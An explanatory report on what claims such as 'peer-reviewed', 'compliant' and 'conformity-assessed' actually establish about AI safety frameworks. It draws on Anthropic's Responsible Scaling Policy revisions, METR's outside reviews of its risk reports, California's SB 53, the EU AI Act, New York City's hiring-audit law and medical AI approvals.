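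A paper may also contain an experiment, such as a trial of the framework's decision rules. The experiment is then the evidence, and the referees' approval is one check on its design and reporting. Referees can miss basic problems. Bean and colleagues found many weaknesses in benchmarks from papers that leading conferences had accepted.

The framework may also have changed by the time the paper appears. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A paper on version 3.2 submitted to a conference in early May and accepted in September would have described a policy that Anthropic had since revised twice.

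### Strong evidence without referees

Much of the best evidence about AI safety has never been through peer review at a journal. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues first appeared as a preprint, a paper released before any journal has accepted it. Its strength comes from its randomised design, which a reader can judge without a referee.

Institutes and companies can also report on things that journal referees would never see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development (R&D). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about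 twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot weigh it for themselves. They have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

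### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Some developers now invite outside experts to review their safety documents. The best-documented scheme, in section 3.6 of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, covers the company's risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it believes its models are and why it has decided to go ahead with them.

Outside review is mandatory only if two conditions hold together. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The public version of the report must also be "significantly redacted", so that an outsider could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions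 are right. Anthropic decides whether the model qualifies. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions do. (The Trust is a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects members of its board.)

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, objected that the conditions in the February 2026 version were narrow and that the company would in effect be assessing its own work. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand a public or private review of any risk report. The Trust had not demanded one for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

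Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors must also have no close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The organisation's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

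Reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments should cover four matters:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- where the reviewer disagrees, and why
- what would reduce the risks further

Reviewers also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but the policy otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

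### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR completed one such review in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic did not think the model had reached the relevant threshold, so the policy did not require a review, and both sides treated this one as a pilot.

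Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement, which included an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also draw on material from its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees' opinions instead. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence.

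The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so the answers could not show that the risk was very low. The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. In one table, for example, Anthropic asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

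Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but correspondence with METR revealed that one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) refers readers to its original review, which recorded this as a significant issue. It also wrote an updated review that dropped the point, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. A journal referee with only the manuscript could hardly have found this error.

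METR also questioned Anthropic's argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields, because it didn't explain why AI research should be automated first. METR's other objection was that AI might speed up research dangerously before it could take over completely. Progress could accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.

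Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Saying "METR agreed with our risk report" would be true but badly misleading, because METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish the conclusion.

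METR itself states most of the review's limits. The review covered only one section of the report and left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR lacked the expertise to investigate closely whether AI research was a good early indicator for those fields. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither.

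### Access and control in later reviews

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers had far more material for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

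| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February report | The report, a non-public supplement, correspondence with Anthropic and material from an earlier review | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Automated R&D, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

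With that greater access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. It is useful for an outside reviewer to disagree publicly with a developer about a threshold, even if the reviewer turns out to be wrong.

The terms of review are still changing. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and would be allowed to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Neither review of the August report took place under this arrangement.

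In peer review, a journal's editor picks the referees, and authors cannot suppress the verdict because the editor can reject the paper. Anthropic, by contrast, picks its own reviewers and publishes its risk reports whatever the reviewers conclude. But its reviewers see internal evidence and sign public criticism, whereas journal referees usually do neither.

These reviews also fall short of a systematic audit against set criteria. METR graded the report's reasoning on its own scale, but it chose which claims to grade, and in the February review it worked largely from documents and summaries that Anthropic supplied. METR takes no payment from developers, though they give it access and computing credits. Anthropic's policy separately provides for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. That review is closer to an audit, but it does not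 examine whether the procedures led to good decisions.

If the company in the invented claim means that outside experts commented on its risk report, "peer-reviewed" is the wrong term. It should name the experts and link to what they wrote. If it means that a conference accepted a paper, it could say this:

> In September 2025 a machine-learning conference accepted our paper proposing version 1 of this framework, which we have since revised. Referees judged the manuscript's originality, method and reasoning. They did not test our models or check whether we follow the framework. No independent team has replicated the paper's experiments.

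## Compliance: following a rule or one's own policy

Compliance is conduct that meets a binding rule or a policy that a company has set for itself. A compliance reviewer asks whether the company did what the rule or policy required. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it asked whether the reasoning was sound, which is usually harder to answer but more informative. Compliance is evidence only that the company did what the rule or policy demands. For example, a driver going 29 miles an hour in a 30 zone complies with the speed limit even if the road is too icy for that speed to be safe.

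### What a rule can demand

Suppose a regulator worries that AI models will help people carry out cyberattacks. It could require companies to publish a policy on the subject, which is a rule about documents. It could require them to test every model before release, which is a rule about procedures. Or it could require them to block at least 95% of requests for such help, which is a rule about outcomes. A company might publish a policy, test its model, find that its filter blocks only 10% of these requests, and release the model anyway. It would still have complied with the rules about documents and procedures.

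Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but checking whether it follows a procedure requires access to its records. A rule about outcomes would protect the public most, but the regulator would have to choose a measure and a pass mark, and someone would have to test against them. That is difficult for AI, so legislators have mostly settled for requiring documents and procedures.

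Companies have the same difficulty when they write rules for themselves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from a model. This is close to an outcome rule, but according to a footnote, the policy did not fix the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or the criteria for passing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the requirement.

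### Laws, codes and guidance

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it, and a public authority can penalise a breach. A voluntary code applies to companies that sign it. Guidance is advice, and a company can ignore it without breaking a rule.

Calling an AI safety framework "NIST compliant" is strange, because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. It is hard to say what a company would have to do to fail. NIST says the actions in its guide are not a checklist, so two organisations can both use it, choose different parts and end up with very different practices. A company could more accurately say that it used the guide to organise its risk management, and then list what it did.

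The phrase makes more sense for some of NIST's other publications. US federal agencies, for example, have to follow its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. And if a customer writes a voluntary guide into a contract, the supplier has to comply with the contract. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to align its security "where appropriate" with several outside documents, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 42001. "Align" describes the relationship better than "comply", but it is even harder to check.

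### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 legally binds a company to its own framework. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It applies in full to "large frontier developers", which train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill's official digest (reproduced by Plural Policy). The framework must cover topics such as how the company uses national standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. Another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), notes that companies must also update the framework every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

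The legislature let each company choose its own threshold, high or low, for deciding that a model is dangerous. The company must describe how it decides, and it must follow its framework once published. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered in full. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier maximum was $10 million, and legislators also added an exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

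What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, as Stelling and colleagues also note. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate" cyber testing before every release, and the company releases three models after a single afternoon of tests. The Attorney General would have to show that an afternoon was not appropriate, and a court might then have to decide whether the company had committed one violation or three. The company could also have weakened the promise beforehand, since SB 53 allows changes as long as the company publishes a materially changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

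This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. Outsiders learn more about what a company will do from a detailed framework, but the Attorney General also has more to enforce. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had made some of its new safety goals non-binding so that missing them could not violate SB 53. He was speculating, and Anthropic gives a different reason, saying it wanted ambitious goals against which it would publicly grade its own progress.

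Anthropic also deals with its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. A reader told that "Anthropic complies with its framework" would therefore need to know whether this refers to a document written to satisfy the law or to a voluntary policy.

### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, among other duties. Until European standards exist that carry a legal presumption of conformity, these companies may rely on the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties.

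Stelling and colleagues write that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code. This is shorthand, since a signature is only a promise to follow the Code, and a company can break that promise. Even a company that keeps it has not conclusively shown that it meets its legal duties. The Code's opening statement of objectives warns that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with those duties.

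A signature still has some value, because the company has publicly accepted a detailed set of commitments, and the EU's AI Office can compare the company's conduct with those commitments and with the framework the company supplies. Refusing to sign does not breach the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it had to demonstrate compliance by other means.

The Code also covers only the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that builds one of these models into a tool for screening job applicants may have further duties under other parts of the Act. A company that says it complies with the EU AI Act is therefore claiming much more than that it signed the Code, and its safety framework alone could not support that claim.

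### Promises that are hard to break

The value of complying with a framework depends on how firmly the company wrote it. This is where Stelling and colleagues' scores are most useful. One reason for the low marks (the median was 18%) is that the researchers gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". They also recorded how two companies changed their wording between versions:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
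|---|---|---|
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, outside testers | Would have outside red teams test its safeguards | May show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |

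Under its earlier framework, xAI would have broken its promise if it had waited a month to contact the police. The later framework uses the word "may", so xAI could wait a month or never call and still comply. Google DeepMind's newer threshold can in principle be crossed, but without the figure of twice the old rate, people can argue for a long time about whether it has been.

Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether either became less careful. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practices, or might have learned that the original commitment was badly designed.

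There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, because companies are preparing for abilities that no model yet has, and a rigid promise may turn out to require the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion can suit a document meant to help a company learn. But it works badly when the document is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, and SB 53 and the EU's Code now give frameworks that role. Firmer promises also seem feasible, since a framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

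The scores cover only texts, and they have other limits. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hired an incompetent auditor. The scoring also required judgement.

None of the scores measures whether a company complied with its own framework. Cohere, which scored 8%, and Anthropic, which scored 34%, could each have followed theirs perfectly, and Cohere might have found this easier because it had promised less.

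Outsiders would also need someone to check whether a company follows its framework, and few companies had committed to that. G42 scored 90% on external review, partly because it promised annual outside audits of its compliance with its framework. OpenAI promised outside testing of its safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

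### Anthropic's procedural review

Anthropic promises a yearly outside review, which its policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That limit was already in version 2.2 of the policy, and Anthropic kept it in version 3.4, from July 2026.

A reviewer working within this limit can check that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved them, and that the board received them. These checks are useful because it is worrying when a company skips its own steps under commercial pressure. But the February 2026 risk report could have passed all of them despite the badly designed staff survey, whose faults METR found by examining the report's argument.

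The company also has considerable influence over what its rules mean. Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text later. Somebody has to interpret the policy, and this is still one of the officer's duties, but an outside reviewer who accepts the officer's interpretation will find fewer breaches than one who reads the text independently.

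### How a policy change can make compliance easier

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once, Anthropic would first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

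A footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Mowshowitz points out that this omits the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which commits it only to considering a pause.

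If Anthropic built a model it could not adequately secure while a careless competitor was about to release a similar one, carrying on would have broken the old policy unless Anthropic invoked the footnote. Under the new policy, Anthropic could carry on and still comply if it disclosed the risk and followed the required approval steps, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Anthropic gave its reasons at length. Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also described three practical problems:

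- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called the highest of its security standards for model weights "currently not possible".

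The company acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was "easy to achieve", but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the new version at first but became more positive, because they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not honour. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. Their main concern is still that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

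The argument for candour is persuasive, and the escape clause always made the old promise weaker than many people believed. But even a candid change alters what compliance means, so clean procedural reviews from 2025 and 2026 would measure Anthropic against different commitments.

Smaller edits can have the same effect. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its next level of safeguards, so that it no longer required protection against employees with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic said the main danger at that level was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an insider. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

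### A hiring law in New York City

SB 53 is too new to have much of a record, but New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring since July 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

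The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

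Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply fully, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and does not test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. An employer can therefore truthfully say that its hiring tool complies with Local Law 144 even if the tool is severely biased.

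It is also hard to tell who has complied. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

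Nearly all of the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. A company's statement that the city had found no violation would therefore have been weak evidence of compliance, and even weaker evidence of fairness.

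The company in the invented claim could avoid most of these problems by naming the rule, the period and whoever checked. In place of "compliant with the EU AI Act", it might write:

> We signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. Signing does not prove that we comply with the AI Act. An outside firm checked whether we kept the eight procedural commitments in version 2 of our framework from January to June 2026. We kept seven and missed the eighth by publishing one risk report three weeks late. The firm did not assess whether these procedures keep risk acceptable.

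## Conformity assessment: showing that stated requirements are met

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A company can comply with a rule without demonstrating this to anyone, so compliance alone is not conformity assessment. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that somebody has stated, for example in a law or a technical standard. It can be precise, like a maximum voltage, or general, like "appropriate accuracy".

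The object of a conformity assessment can be almost anything, including a product, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation. A safety framework could therefore undergo one if somebody first stated what the framework had to contain or achieve. As with compliance, the value of the result depends heavily on what those requirements are.

### From selection to surveillance

Conformity assessment has four stages. For a filter that must block at least 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, they would go like this:

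1. Selection: the assessor decides which version of the filter to examine and which requests to send.
2. Determination: the assessor sends the requests and counts how many the filter blocks.
3. Review and attestation: somebody considers whether the sample and the test were adequate, decides whether the filter meets the requirement, and issues a statement to that effect.
4. Surveillance: the assessor repeats the checks from time to time to find out whether the statement still holds.

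The review is important because it can catch tests that were too easy. If a filter blocked 96% of a set of clumsy requests, for example, a competent reviewer would reject the result. Without surveillance, a statement describes the filter only as it was on the day of the test. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it if the filter stops meeting the requirement. A client can also ask for a withdrawal, so a withdrawn statement is not always a sign of failure.

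Determination can take several forms. Testing means using a set procedure to measure some characteristic, such as the share of requests that the filter blocks. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it conforms, which takes professional judgement if the requirements are general. It would be hard to test whether recruiters have "appropriate" oversight of a ranking tool, but an experienced inspector could form a view.

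The final statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. (Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent and impartial.) Neither a declaration nor a certification necessarily means that anyone ran a test. If a scheme requires only documents, a certifier can properly issue a certificate after reading them.

ISO/IEC also define "validation" more narrowly than empirical validation. Under the standard, validating a claim means confirming that it is plausible for a particular intended use, through objective evidence that it fulfils specified requirements. A forecast that a new filter will block 95% of attacks could be validated because its assumptions were sound and its method well documented, before anyone had attacked the filter. A company that uses "validated" in this sense has not necessarily shown that its safeguards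 work.

### Who does the assessing

"Conformity-assessed" also does not specify who did the assessment. If the provider assesses its own product, the assessment is first-party. It is also first-party if a consultant does it on the provider's behalf and under its control, so an "external assessment" can still be first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the object, such as an employer who tests a hiring tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

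Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality means objectivity about the result. An assessor that no other organisation controls is independent, but it may not be impartial if it is eager to get the provider's business next year.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or biometrics, or because it is a safety component in a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.

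Who checks depends on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the rules in their 2024 wording, which the EU amended in 2026:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has applied the relevant European standards or specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
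| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

Providers that assess their own systems follow a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the legal text. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process.

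A notified body is an assessor that an EU member state has designated for this work. Under Annex VII of the Act, it assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. Providers may normally choose any notified body. For biometric systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body.

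After either procedure, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers in Europe. The marking is the provider's own claim that the product meets EU requirements, though people often mistake it for a public authority's approval. If a notified body took part in an AI system's assessment, the body's identification number follows the letters, so a hiring tool's marking will have no number.

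### A hiring tool from design to sale

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists screening and ranking among the typical uses that may be high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on how much the system actually influences decisions, so having a recruiter click "approve" at the end may not keep the tool out of the high-risk category.

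The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure, so the company has to choose a measure. It tests the tool on 5,000 old applications and finds that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 88% of the time. It also finds that the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The company decides that both results are acceptable, writes down its reasons, signs the declaration and starts selling the tool.

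All of this could be careful and honest. But if the recruiters were prejudiced, 88% agreement mostly measures how well the tool has learned to copy them. An outsider might have spotted that, and no outsider had to look:

| Stage | Who acts | Does an outsider look? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the tool is high-risk | The provider | Only if an authority questions the decision |
| Choosing the measures and the test data | The provider | No |
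| Running the tests | The provider | No |
| Reviewing the results and signing the declaration | The provider | No |
| Buying the tool | The employer | Only if it asks for the evidence and the provider agrees |
| Using the tool | The employer, while the provider monitors performance | Only if an authority investigates |

In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is the central authority for such investigations. The tool may have ranked thousands of people before the agency opens one.

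New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor but sets no minimum result, whereas the EU sets requirements for the whole system and leaves the provider to check them.

Decent arguments support the EU's choice. A provider that signs a declaration takes legal responsibility for the system, and authorities can later demand its documentation. Checking every hiring tool from outside would also take many assessors who understand both recruitment and machine learning. The European Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

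A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For tools that keep learning after they go on sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented it at the time of the first assessment. This sensibly avoids constant reassessment, but it relies heavily on the provider's original plan.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

A harmonised standard would help a company that is unsure what "appropriate accuracy" means. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. If a system conforms to one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. The presumption doesn't extend to anything the standard leaves out, and an authority can still show that the system falls short.

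These standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act partly for this reason. Its recitals also cite delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Little seems to have changed by October 2026, when Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant, described the development of standards as protracted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) and said that member states were still establishing their market surveillance authorities.

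The EU has therefore postponed the high-risk rules. The date for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The date for AI in products covered by Annex I is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

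If there is no harmonised standard to apply, and no official specification in its place, a biometrics provider must go to a notified body for outside assessment. A hiring provider will still assess itself, with less guidance on how to do it.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the terms differ for public authorities. If two rival companies launched very similar hiring tools in November 2027 and January 2028, only the later tool would need a conformity assessment. Until the rules apply, a company that calls its hiring tool "conformity-assessed under the AI Act" can only be describing work it did early and voluntarily.

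### General-purpose models and company policies

Article 43 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. It does not apply to a company's safety framework or to a general-purpose model. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The separation makes practical sense. An assessor can ask whether a hiring tool ranks candidates fairly because there are jobs, applications and rankings to examine. The model underneath might also write poems, summarise contracts and fix software. Its developer cannot know every use in advance, so it is hard to say what "appropriate accuracy" would mean across all its uses.

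Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers whose models pose systemic risk have further duties, and can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. But the Act does not provide for a CE marking on these models or require a notified body to assess them before release.

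A safety framework is even further from Article 43, because it is a company document, not a product the company sells. If the company built its model into a hiring tool, the tool would need an assessment. Passing that assessment would not show whether the company would hold back a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Outside the Act, someone could assess a framework against another list of requirements. Stelling and colleagues did part of this when they scored twelve frameworks, but they issued no statements of conformity. A company could also write its own requirements, check itself against them and declare that it had passed. That would count as conformity assessment under ISO/IEC's definition, which is a good reason to ask for the requirements before relying on the result.

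### Approval and published evidence in medical AI

Medical AI is the best field for judging how much the public can learn from an approval, because companies have put AI devices through official procedures for years and researchers have counted the published studies. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) identified 100 AI products for interpreting medical scans that had a CE marking by April 2020. They searched for peer-reviewed papers that tested each product on human data not used to train it, and asked the vendors for any others.

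The papers were sorted into six levels by what each was meant to show. Level 1 covers whether the software is technically or clinically feasible, level 2 whether it is accurate on its own, and level 3 whether it improves doctors' diagnoses. Levels 4 to 6 cover treatment decisions, patients' health, and costs and benefits to society.

No qualifying paper was found for 64 of the 100 products. The other 36 had 237 papers in total, mostly about accuracy, and only 18 products had evidence at level 3 or above. Showing accuracy may be enough, though, for a product that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand.

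The CE marking could rest on very different amounts of checking. At least 32 of the products were in class I, the lowest risk class, so their makers had certified them without outside help. Another 53 were in class IIa, for which a notified body examines the validation results, among other things. The researchers could not establish the class of the remaining 15. Some products that did similar jobs were in different classes, so a notified body had examined one but not its competitor.

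Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise for 173 products on the market in March 2023. By then 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, and 31% had evidence at level 3 or above. Among the 85 products that appeared in both reviews, the share with published evidence rose from 39% to 81%. This is progress, but it also means many products were on sale with a CE marking before anyone published a study of them. Vendors were involved in more than half of the newer papers, and only 16% of those papers used a prospective design.

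In the United States, most AI devices reach the market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. According to MedTech Dive, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked in *Nature Medicine* at 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2022. They asked whether anyone had tested each device on real patient data for safety and effectiveness:

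| Clinical validation | Devices |
|---|---|
| None found | 226 |
| Retrospective, before use in patient care or on older data | 144 |
| Prospective, in patient care or on data collected after the study began | 148 |

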